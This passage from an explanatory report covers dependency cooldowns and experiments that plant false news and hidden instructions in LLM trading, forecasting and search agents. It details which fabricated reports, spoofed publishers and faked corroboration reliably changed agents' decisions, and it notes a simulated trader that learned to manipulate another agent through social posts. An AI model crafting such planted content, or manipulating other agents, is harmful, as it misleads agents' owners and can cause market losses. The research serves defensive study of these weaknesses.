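Any study of detected attacks also leaves out those that nobody has found. *CHASE* (2026), a study of malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud services and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. A week's wait would have made almost no difference to most people who downloaded it. A short wait also doesn't reveal ordinary programming errors. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that half of the security flaws in npm packages took about 71 months or more to reach public databases after the first affected version appeared.

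### Waiting periods in use

The longest waiting period now in use is several thousand times the shortest. Nesbitt's survey covers most of those below. The figure for npm is from OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning*, and the figure for the package manager pnpm is from its own *Mitigating supply chain attacks*.

| Where | Usual wait | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| npm, during an automatic scan before release | About 5 minutes, 15 or more at busy times | |
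| Extensions for the code editor VS Code | 2 hours | Manual updates and trusted publishers |
| pnpm | 1 day | May install a newer version if no older one fits |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update program | 3 days | Security updates |
| Debian, from its "unstable" to its "testing" collection | 2 to 10 days | |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | |

The exceptions to a delay matter as much as its length. Santos-Grueiro calls pnpm's default "loose" because it lets a new release through when no version that suits the project is old enough. Recent versions of pnpm strictly enforce a wait that users set themselves. The date from which the wait is counted can also create a gap. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from the date a programmer saved the code, not the release date. As Nesbitt points out, code saved 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait.

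Few projects used cooldowns while they were optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135, or 9%, had set one by the end of April 2026, ten months after the option became available. Most chose seven days. None had dropped the setting entirely by the end of the study, so the wait was evidently tolerable. Of the 75 projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automatic checking tool, which suggests that many had not thought about it before.

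In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts most of the world's open-source projects, made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot version updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub defends the length with a review of 21 well-known incidents, most of which a cooldown could have blocked. GitHub also acknowledges that a wait does little against malicious code that lies dormant, sabotage by a package's own author or a compromised build system.

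### If everyone waits, who finds the fault?

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait before installing a package are using everyone else as guinea pigs. If a malicious package can be discovered only after it harms someone who installs it, waiting protects one person by letting another be harmed first. And if everybody waits seven days, nobody gains anything, because the first victims appear on day seven and the discovery comes just after.

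William Woodruff, who helped popularise cooldowns, replies that discovery doesn't depend on victims. Security companies earn money by finding malicious packages early, and they scan new releases whether or not anyone has installed them. If a scanner takes three hours to find a malicious package, it will still take three hours when everybody else waits a week to install it, and nobody will be harmed. In a discussion of Paterson's post, he says that scanning firms had detected the recent attacks, including the one on LiteLLM, and didn't need victims to do so in time.

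Woodruff is probably right about attacks that scanners can recognise. The LiteLLM case is less clear, because PyPI's incident report attributes 13 reports to "concerned users" without indicating whether they had found the code by reading it or by running it. Some faults appear only in use, and if everyone waited, they would be found later. According to Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), Woodruff also considers universal waiting unrealistic, because some people will always want the newest version. *Pinning Is Futile* (2026) proposes a more deliberate arrangement, in which a few of the most important projects would review updates promptly and so help everyone else find malicious ones early.

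Paterson would rather have the registry hold each new release in a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before the public gets it. The package's author would receive a notice that a release was waiting and could stop it if a thief had sent it. Woodruff agrees that this would be better but doubts that programmers will readily give up instant publishing.

GitHub, which owns npm, has introduced parts of this idea. It announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) that npm would scan new versions before anyone could install them. OpenSourceMalware welcomes this but objects that GitHub gives no figures on how well the scanner works, and that npm was already scanning every version after release. A wait of only a few minutes leaves people little time to report problems, so protection depends almost entirely on the scanner.

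GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an optional feature that holds a release until an author approves it with a second proof of identity. In half of the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the thief had only a publishing token, a kind of password that lets software upload a release. Requiring approval might have stopped those attacks. It would be less reliable in the other half, where the thief controlled the author's account.

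### Late fixes are also dangerous

A cooldown that keeps out new attacks can also delay fixes for old flaws. *YUL* (2026), a study of how programming agents choose packages, warns that cooldowns lengthen the time projects spend on versions with known flaws. The problem is worse with agents because they often choose an outdated version and immediately run code that depends on it. A human programmer might not run the new code until later, when an update could be available.

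Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the wait. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it automatically when the version a project already uses has a published security warning. Both exemptions depend on someone labeling the fix as a security fix, and attackers could try to get that label for their own releases. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how serious this risk is. One said that anybody can file a security warning, and another replied that an attacker would hardly want to draw attention to a malicious release by filing one.

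Whether a delay does more good than harm depends on the user. Woodruff estimates that a cooldown reduces exposure to these attacks by 80% to 90% with almost no downside. The blog post *dependency cooldown considered harmful* uses a numerical model to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that a typical service loses more from late fixes than it gains from waiting, and that a delay is worthwhile only if a malicious package would do at least 100,000 times as much damage as an unrepaired flaw. It accepts that payment and identity services may meet that condition. The post criticizes a flat delay on every release, so the disagreement is smaller for tools that let security fixes through immediately.

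### When waiting pays: an illustration

A simple model can show when a delay is worth its cost. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. An agent receives an item of news that is false with probability *p*. If the news is true, acting at once gains *V*. If it is false, acting loses *L*. The gain from true news shrinks over time at rate *a*, because other people act first, and falsehoods come to light at rate *b*. The agent waits *t* minutes, checks again, and acts only if nobody has exposed the news as false. The expected result is

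E(t) = (1 − p)V e^(−at) − pL e^(−bt)

The first term is the gain from true news, reduced by the wait. The second is the loss from false news that nobody has exposed yet. If *b* is greater than *a*, the expected loss shrinks faster than the expected gain, so waiting may help. The best moment to act is when one more minute would cost as much in lost gains as it would save in avoided losses:

a(1 − p)V e^(−at) = bpL e^(−bt)

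Dividing both sides by a(1 − p)V e^(−bt) gives e^((b − a)t) = bpL ÷ [a(1 − p)V], and taking logarithms gives the best wait:

t* = ln[bpL ÷ (a(1 − p)V)] ÷ (b − a)

If this is negative, the agent should act at once.

Suppose 1% of items are false, and acting on a true item earns $100 while acting on a false one costs $20,000. The gain halves every 60 minutes, and half of the remaining false items are discovered every 10 minutes. The rates are ln 2 divided by these half-lives, so *a* is about 0.0116 per minute and *b* is about 0.0693 per minute.

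| Wait | Expected gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $99 | $200 | −$101 |
| 10 minutes | $88 | $100 | −$12 |
| 20 minutes | $79 | $50 | +$29 |
| 43 minutes | $60 | $10 | +$50 |
| 60 minutes | $50 | $3 | +$46 |
| 120 minutes | $25 | less than $1 | +$25 |

The best wait is about 43 minutes, but any wait from 30 to 60 minutes yields at least $45. IEX's 350-microsecond delay would improve the result by less than a hundredth of a cent. Waiting helps only if the agent then takes a second look to see whether anyone has exposed the news. If it waits 43 minutes and acts without checking, it still bears the full expected loss of $200 and has given up part of the gain. Its result is then −$140, which is worse than not waiting.

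If *a* is greater than *b*, the gain disappears faster than falsehoods come to light, and waiting never helps. If acting at once has a positive expected result, any delay reduces it. If the expected result is negative, the expected gain stays below the expected loss however long the agent waits, so the agent should not act at all. Swapping the two half-lives in the example produces this second case, so the agent should ignore the news.

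When trading on headlines, waiting long enough to catch a false report often means missing most of the profit, which may be gone within seconds while a denial takes minutes. Delay works better for routine software updates, because a new feature is usually worth almost as much after three days, by which time most known malicious releases are offline. An urgent security fix loses its value much faster because attackers may already be exploiting the flaw, so it makes sense to exempt it from the delay.

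The model makes long waits look more effective than they are, because its discovery rate for falsehoods is constant. If malicious packages disappeared at a constant rate with a half-life of 3.1 hours, fewer than one in 200 would last a day. Four or five of the 41 releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample lasted that long. Obvious attacks are found quickly, and those that remain are harder to find.

Some falsehoods are never exposed. If these make up one in ten, $20 of the expected loss remains however long the agent waits, and the result after 43 minutes falls from $50 to $31. If they make up three in ten, the expected result is negative after any wait, and the agent should not act on the news without another way to check it.

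## Experiments that feed false news to language-model agents

Waiting to check a report is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise act on false ones. Researchers test how often it would by giving an agent the same market data with and without a planted story and comparing the two decisions. The trades are simulated, and nobody outside the experiment sees the story. In one such experiment, Wang and Saxena found that fabricated news changed 62% of a trading agent's decisions.

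### One small agent and 15 stocks

Wang and Saxena's main agent is about 130 lines of code around a single request to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The request contains a stock's recent prices and technical indicators, the agent's cash and holdings, and a block of news. The model has instructions to follow price trends, and it answers with buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. It has no tools, so it cannot look anything up. They chose a small model because profits from news vanish within minutes, and larger models are slower and cost more.

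They first recorded what the agent would do with each of 15 American stocks when the news was ordinary. Then they added a planted text, ran the agent ten times and calculated

attack success rate = runs in which the action or the number of shares changed ÷ all runs

Suppose the agent would normally hold Apple. If it sells in six of the ten runs, buys in one and holds in three, the success rate is 70%. The purchase counts as a success even if the planted story was bad news, and the rate doesn't depend on whether the agent loses money. Wang and Saxena also ran the agent 150 times without any planted text, and its decision never changed, so random variation can't explain the results.

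| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false event | 79% |
| A panel of false technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 62% |
| A few hand-picked indicators | 53% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has turned | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **Planted instructions** | **14%** |

These figures come from 6,750 runs, and smaller tests bring the total to about 10,000 decisions.

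The gap between false information and instructions is large, but it partly reflects the choice of attacks. A quarter of the instructions tried to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have. Excluding those instructions raises the figure for instructions to 16%. The hand-picked indicators also came with an instruction to consider nothing else, so that category is not purely false information.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no such gap in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*. They planted material in a tenth of the items read by a team of GPT-4.1 agents, and counted an attack as successful only when the team switched to the trade the attacker wanted. False articles succeeded in about 21% of cases and hidden instructions in about 27%, a difference that was not statistically significant. False news is therefore a serious threat to trading agents, but not always a bigger one than hidden instructions.

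### Which false reports worked

Two false reports changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One described a chief executive's arrest, and the other described a finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue. Wang and Saxena wrote each report in about 30 words and did not adjust either to the agent's responses. The ten runs on each stock are nearly repeats of one another, so the result is better counted as 15 successes out of 15 than as 150 out of 150, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

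When Wang and Saxena removed either the named authority or the breaking-news wording from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the alleged event was the same. Describing a report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%. The agent apparently responded to signs of credibility that anyone can type. But the researchers tried each wording on only one stock, five times, so the drop to zero may not hold more widely.

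Adding ordinary headlines did not protect the agent. A single false report still changed every decision on the three stocks tested, even when surrounded by up to 240 other headlines. These came from a pool of 12 about the general market, and none contradicted the false claim, so the experiment did not test whether a denial would protect the agent.

A false report about one company changed the agent's decisions about another only 7% of the time. False indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold a stock but only 12% when it was about to buy, probably because the real indicators already supported buying. False reports of good earnings succeeded 71% of the time, and false reports of bad earnings 22%. Part of this gap comes from how success was measured, since an agent that owns no shares may respond to bad news by continuing to do nothing.

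Subtler falsehoods were less effective in another experiment. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to genuine Bitcoin news, such as altering a figure or a cause, and used the agent's reactions to choose later changes. They also edited the agent's standing instructions, for example to make it overconfident, which someone who can only post news could not do. Planted items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but only 27% of its decisions changed. The agents and markets differ too much for a strict comparison with the 62%, and neither figure measures how often false news fools trading agents in general.

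### Results for larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs each. Two of the five attacks were false events, so they count double in the last column.

| Model | False event | Vague sentiment | False indicators | Apparent agreement | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
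| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o seems to have compared the false indicators with the real ones in the same request, which it could not do with an arrest that supposedly happened overnight. GPT-5 ignored the false events for the two stocks it did not hold, but for the three it already held, they changed its decision in anywhere from a third to all of the runs. Its overall rate was no better than GPT-4o's, though with so few stocks even a fairly large difference could be due to chance.

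In these tests, the planted text came at the end of the news and was labeled as adversarial. Fake news outside an experiment has no such label, so Wang and Saxena tried 12 false reports both with the label and as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed.

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

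Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune in the labelled test, but a later test showed that it was not. The change of position may explain some of the difference. The 12 reports had also worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so a random selection might have been less effective. The researchers gave GPT-5 only the labelled test, so its 45% may be too low.

The same Claude model did very well at a different task. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put manipulated pages into the search results of agents answering questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Across 13 models, the rate at which agents recommended the product or service those pages promoted ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude may have done worse at trading because an agent reading a report of an arrest an hour ago has much less to compare it with than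 a search agent, which can check a suspicious page against other results and what the model learned about the product in training.

### Old hoaxes shown to newer models

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) put three newer models in charge of 300 shares and asked each for a single order. The models received recent prices and either no news, an invented report or one of four real hoaxes. The hoaxes were the Emulex press release, the AP tweet, a fake tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. The table shows how often each model sold.

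| Planted item | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an SEC investigation, no source | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon report, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |

When the models sold in response to the invented report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold after a price fall even without any news, but Luna never did, so the report must have caused Luna's sales.

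Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those it said that the item needed confirmation. Luna had no way to seek confirmation, so holding was sensible. But it sold every time it saw the Emulex release and usually sold on the invented report, which named no source. Its caution evidently depended on the type of story. These sales also show that removing the source, which made a false report harmless with GPT-4o-mini, does not always have that effect.

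Gemini seems to have recognised the AP tweet from its training data. When the tweet included Obama's name, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions. In 98 of the other 116 answers, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Replacing the name with "the President" raised the share of decisions to sell to 96%. Tests that use famous hoaxes word for word can therefore make a model look more careful than it is, because remembering an old hoax does not protect it against a new one.

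A model that can recognise a falsehood may still act on it. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), researchers planted invented claims in material that models used to rank options. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 identified the planted passages as fake in at least 98% of trials. But they rarely objected to the same passages while ranking, and the passages influenced the results.

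None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest available in December 2026. A stronger model might be better at spotting contradictions and more willing to wait. But it still couldn't verify a fresh report from the wording alone, so the outcome would depend largely on whether the agent has a search tool and uses it before trading.

### Teams of agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such teams with a single agent on eight stocks, using one planted text of each type.

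| Arrangement | How the team decides | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and trades | 75% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Hierarchy | Three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, then a trader reads the debate | 74% |

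The teams did not filter out the false claim, which appeared in at least one agent's report in every run. In the hierarchy, the trader received a hedged summary that combined the claim with the other analysts' views, and usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to each other until it looked like a consensus. The false tariff report of April 2025 spread in a similar way, with several outlets carrying a claim that none of them had confirmed.

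The experiment can't show whether the hierarchy scored 9% because it could tell false news from true or because it tended not to trade. A team that ignored every headline would have scored even better. Without planted text, the hierarchy made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade. The researchers did not test whether it would act on urgent news that was true.

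Na and colleagues found that the best team arrangement depends on what the attacker wants. In one team, three GPT-4.1 analysts decided by majority vote. False articles aimed at one analyst almost never caused a sale (0.7%), but they caused a purchase on 44% of the days when the team would not otherwise have bought. On about 45% of those days, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote completed a majority.

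When one agent combined the three reports, the team resisted attempts to cause a sale less well than the vote did (6%), but resisted attempts to cause a purchase better (24%). With Qwen3, a Chinese model, those figures rose to 17% and 67%. When Na and colleagues combined three types of attack aimed at causing purchases, every team did better than a single agent, though some only slightly. Dividing the work among agents therefore seems to help, but a particular arrangement can't be expected to achieve 9% elsewhere.

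### When a changed decision costs money

False news that changes an agent's trades can still leave its owner richer, because the market determines whether those trades make money. Wang and Saxena gave their agent $10,000, let it borrow another $10,000, and ran it on two months of real prices for six stocks. A single false report made little difference to the final balance. A sustained campaign of false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one of the stocks it bought rose sharply. A campaign of false bad news cost it $309.

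The owner was still worse off in one respect, because the campaign of good news increased the account's largest fall from its peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points, a risk the owner had not chosen.

Na and colleagues also found that isolated errors cost little. Attempts to change one day's decision with false articles raised the final balance of a $100,000 account by an average of $4. Sustained attacks cost the owner much more. The team that decided by vote normally beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points, but its lead shrank to 0.3 points when false articles kept pushing it to buy.

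In *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), genuine news raised a trading agent's return, but adding false news reduced it to less than the agent earned with no news at all. The agent, which chose its own tools, started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large technology and other companies at October's prices, with no trading costs. It returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% when the researchers mixed in invented crises and breakthroughs.

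These figures cover a single month, and the agent with genuine news had at one point put 80% of its money into one stock, so luck could easily account for a few hundred dollars. Yan and colleagues also tested an agent that follows fixed steps. It earned 5.83% with false news, which they describe as close to its normal performance. But in their other experiments, the same type of agent earned only about 1% without any attack, so we can't tell from this comparison how false news affected it.

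A brief attack can sometimes have a lasting effect. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which researchers altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual returns fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and by 17.70 points in the worst case.

### Forecasters that read planted articles

Experiments outside trading can check a model's answer against what really happened. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, such as whether a cryptocurrency company would become insolvent. Forecasting programs searched 17.4 million news articles from before each question's forecast date, summarised the most relevant ones and gave a probability. The researchers added articles that a language model had written to support one answer.

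One false article moved 56% of the forecasts it targeted across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Some of this movement was not due to the false content, since rerunning the program alone moved 12% of forecasts across the line and adding five balanced articles moved up to 30%. After subtracting the effect of the balanced articles, five false ones moved an extra 41% to 54% of forecasts.

Lu and Zhang measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Five false articles per question worsened the best program's score from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than always answering 50%.

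That program was also more vulnerable than a less accurate one. Its stricter filter kept fewer articles and only those that were more relevant. The false articles were highly relevant because their author had written them for the question, so the filter mainly removed genuine news.

The same articles had almost exactly the same effect whether they appeared under the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's result for the arrest report, but they removed an authority named within the story, whereas Lu and Zhang changed the outlet that supposedly published it. The forecasters also worked from summaries, which may have omitted the outlet's name. All three forecasters used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the publisher's name might have more effect on larger ones.

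### The cost of a more sceptical agent

People use trading agents to act on news quickly, so an agent that ignored every urgent report would be useless to them. True reports of an arrest, like false ones, name authorities and use the language of breaking news. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that sees only the text cannot block false reports without also blocking true ones that look the same. This seems right for a well-written fake about a new event, although a filter could still catch clumsy fakes.

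Selling after a false report is therefore not necessarily bad judgement. To find out whether an agent is too trusting, researchers need to show it true reports as well.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules, each paired with a genuine one. The models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked them to act on it. Even when they had rated a false notice 3 or lower, the five models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. Asking for the rating apparently made them more careful, because the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the researchers did not ask for it.

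A simple warning about false information reduced harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most cautious of the five, from 29% to 7%. But it also reduced correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common false notices are and how much damage they do. Suppose a share *p* of notices are false, acting on a genuine one gains *V* and acting on a false one loses *L*. The warning pays if

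p × (0.29 − 0.07) × L > (1 − p) × (0.89 − 0.48) × V

If 1% of notices are false, *L* must be at least 185 times *V*. A warning could make sense for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

Chen and colleagues found similar drawbacks in a small extra test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every manipulated page, refused to recommend OpenClaw, a genuine agent program, in 8 of 10 cases that involved no manipulation. Two GPT models made the opposite mistake and accepted fabricated add-ons for agents in 17 of 18 cases.

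An agent can be sceptical of false reports without dismissing true ones if it looks for corroborating evidence beyond the text. Lu and Zhang tested a related method, in which the program made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. With one false article, only 18% of forecasts crossed the threshold, not far above the 12% or 13% expected by chance. With five, 52% did, because the false articles outnumbered the genuine ones.

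Attackers can also fake agreement between sources. Chen and colleagues found that manipulation succeeded more often when more seemingly different sources supported the false claim, while repeating a single source made no difference. The agents therefore gave weight to agreement without establishing that the sources were independent.

Checking the source's name on a report is not enough either. Lu and Zhang limited their program to the 2,000 most common publishers, which stopped false articles from unknown websites. When they put an approved publisher's name on the same articles, the attack's success rate returned to 77%. The four hoaxes in Wang and Saxena's replays came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release distributor, so they would probably all have passed a check of the source's name. An agent needs to contact the alleged source through a separate channel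 or find an outlet that did its own reporting.

Waiting for a second source takes time, and a true exclusive may not have one for an hour. One compromise is to let the agent trade a small amount on an unconfirmed report and the rest after confirmation. Suppose it holds 300 shares at $100 and may sell 60 of them before anyone confirms the news. If the report is true and the price drops by 10% in the meantime, the early sale saves $600, whereas selling everything would have saved $3,000. If the report is false and the agent sells at $95 just before the price recovers, the mistake costs $300 instead of $1,500. The limit reduces gains and losses in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the agent's early trades more accurate, but it does prevent one false story from triggering the sale of all 300 shares.

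## Simulated markets in which many agents read the same headline

If one agent sells 300 shares because of a false report, the price hardly moves and only the agent's owner loses money. But several hundred agents selling the same share within minutes drive the price down, and the late sellers get much less than the share is worth. Wang and Saxena studied this in a simulated stock market. They recorded how often three models bought, sold or held after various price changes, with and without an invented report of an SEC investigation, and fed those frequencies into the simulation. A single invented headline caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and in every run with 300 or more.

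### One share for one hour

The market trades a single share for an hour, in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100, so any other price is a mistake. Each second, the price moves as follows:

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + small random noise

In calm trading the price impact is $0.0004 per share, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. The impact rises up to fivefold when prices become volatile, to imitate the shortage of buyers in May 2010. The agents trade alongside value traders, who buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100. If somebody sells 200 shares per second, the price drops to about $97.50, where the value traders buy 200 per second and the fall stops.

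Each agent manages 300 shares and makes one decision every 240 seconds, roughly the time TradingAgents, a popular published design, took per decision when Wang and Saxena timed it at its fastest settings. The agents start their cycles at different times. The simulation usually draws each decision from the frequencies recorded for the same news and similar price changes, rather than calling a model. DeepSeek always sold on the invented report, so every simulated DeepSeek agent that receives it sells all its shares in one order.

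Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks hits the market. The table gives the average deepest fall over 50 runs.

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

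### Why a few hundred agents are enough

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5%. When the market contained 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline hardly ever caused one (2% of runs). Adding 50 more agents raised the figure to 30%, and doubling the original number raised it to 92%. Together, 200 agents own 60,000 shares, half the number sold in the ten-minute sale that lowers the price by 2.6%.

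These agents do more damage partly because they sell faster, but mostly because each sells 300 shares in a single order. Some of these orders happen to arrive close together, when volatility has already increased their effect on the price. If the orders arrived evenly over 240 seconds, the value traders would stop the fall at about 3%. When each agent split its sale into four equal orders, 200 agents caused no crashes. Splitting did not help with 400 agents, whose selling is heavy enough to push the price down by more than 5% even at a steady rate.

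In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents processed the headline. It then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. In such runs, the agents sold 63% of their owners' shares at least 5% below their true value, and the owners lost an average of 5.2% compared with holding. An attacker who had sold the share short beforehand would have profited without access to any of the agents. Software might learn to do this by itself. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trader that controlled posts on a social feed, learned to manipulate another that followed sentiment, and raised its profit by about 50%.

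The agents can also cause a crash without any false news. DeepSeek often sells when the price has fallen sharply and its position is losing money, so 300 DeepSeek agents turned the ten-minute sale into a flash crash in 94% of runs. Luna never sold without a headline and added no selling to either sale. The results for Gemini are less certain, because each frequency comes from only nine answers. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

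The price fell further when the agents made decisions more often. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the largest shock lowered the price by 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds, compared with 17.3% when they decided every 240 seconds, because the faster agents sold earlier in the decline, before the value traders could absorb the selling.

### A trading pause that never started

Wang and Saxena also added the American price bands, which pause trading if a share stays for 15 seconds at a price 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. After the false headline, the bands did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

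Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. Its five-minute average is then $96.80, so the lower band is at $91.96, just below the current price. The share has lost 8% without reaching the band, because the average that sets the band has fallen too. In the simulation, 400 DeepSeek agents drove the price down by 8.2% with the bands in place.

The bands worked better against the five-minute sale. They paused trading about twice per run, and the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was 12.9% instead of 17.3%. That was still well above the 9.2% fall without agents.

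### Safeguards inside the trading system

The other safeguards work on the agents rather than the whole market. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Ten-minute sale | Five-minute sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Rule-based halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
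| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The rule-based halt is a circuit breaker that applies only to the agents. It freezes their new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. The rule needs no model call, so it can act at once, while many of the agents are still deciding. The halt was the only single safeguard that kept the agents from causing or deepening a crash after all three shocks. The five-minute sale still lowered the price by 9.2%, the same fall as without any agents.

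The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They prevented the agents from joining a fall already under way, but were less reliable against the headline. It still caused a crash in 6% of runs because agents sold before they had lost anything.

Corroboration worked perfectly against the headline, but only because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. When they let a random 200 of the 800 agents accept the headline anyway, the market crashed in at least 80% of runs, because 200 agents were already enough to cause a crash. Corroboration did not help with the two sales, because the agents were reacting to prices, not news.

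### How stop-loss orders made the collapse worse

Wang and Saxena tested a stop-loss order at the same 3% threshold as the hard limit on losses. The stop-loss sells the agent's shares, whereas the hard limit leaves the agent holding them. The first sales lower the price, which brings other accounts to their thresholds, and their sales lower it further.

The 400 agents own 120,000 shares. If they all sold within a few seconds, they would lower the price by $48 even at the price impact of a calm market, and by more once volatility rose. In the simulation, stop-loss orders turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses in which the price fell by more than half. The rule-based halt could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Even with the halt on, the five-minute sale ended in a collapse in all 150 runs.

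These collapses are probably too severe to be realistic. Exchange price bands are good at catching such sudden falls, and more bargain hunters might arrive than the model allows. But the sequence of events is plausible, and stop-loss orders did add to the selling after the fake AP tweet. An individual owner may still want a stop-loss order, because it limits the loss when a company really is failing, but problems arise when many owners choose the same threshold for the same share.

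### What the halts cost

A sensitive halt sometimes stops agents when nothing is wrong. In an hour without any shock, the rule halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would be unable to place new orders for about 24 minutes of every hour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the halts to 0.2 per hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the hard limits, the looser rule still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of what it was without agents.

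The noise settings explain why false halts are so common. Three standard deviations come to less than 25 cents on a $100 share, and a sudden sale of about 600 shares can move the price that far. Two agents selling at the same moment could therefore freeze all the others. An attacker could presumably cause a freeze on purpose, though the researchers did not test this.

The Gemini agents also traded less with the halt and hard limits in place, 4.1% of their holdings per hour instead of 9.8%. The main reason was the 300-share cap, which equals each agent's starting position and so blocks every purchase. With a cap of 600 shares, trading returned to 9.8%, and the hard limits protected the market about as well as before.

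A halt might also trap owners in a share whose true value has fallen, so Wang and Saxena tested an 8% drop in true value. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

This result depends on the agents being slow. The value traders lower the price to about $92 within a couple of minutes, before the first agent's order arrives, so the agents can only sell after the price has fallen. A faster agent that sold at $99 would have saved its owner money, and a halt that stopped it would have been costly.

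### Which assumptions matter

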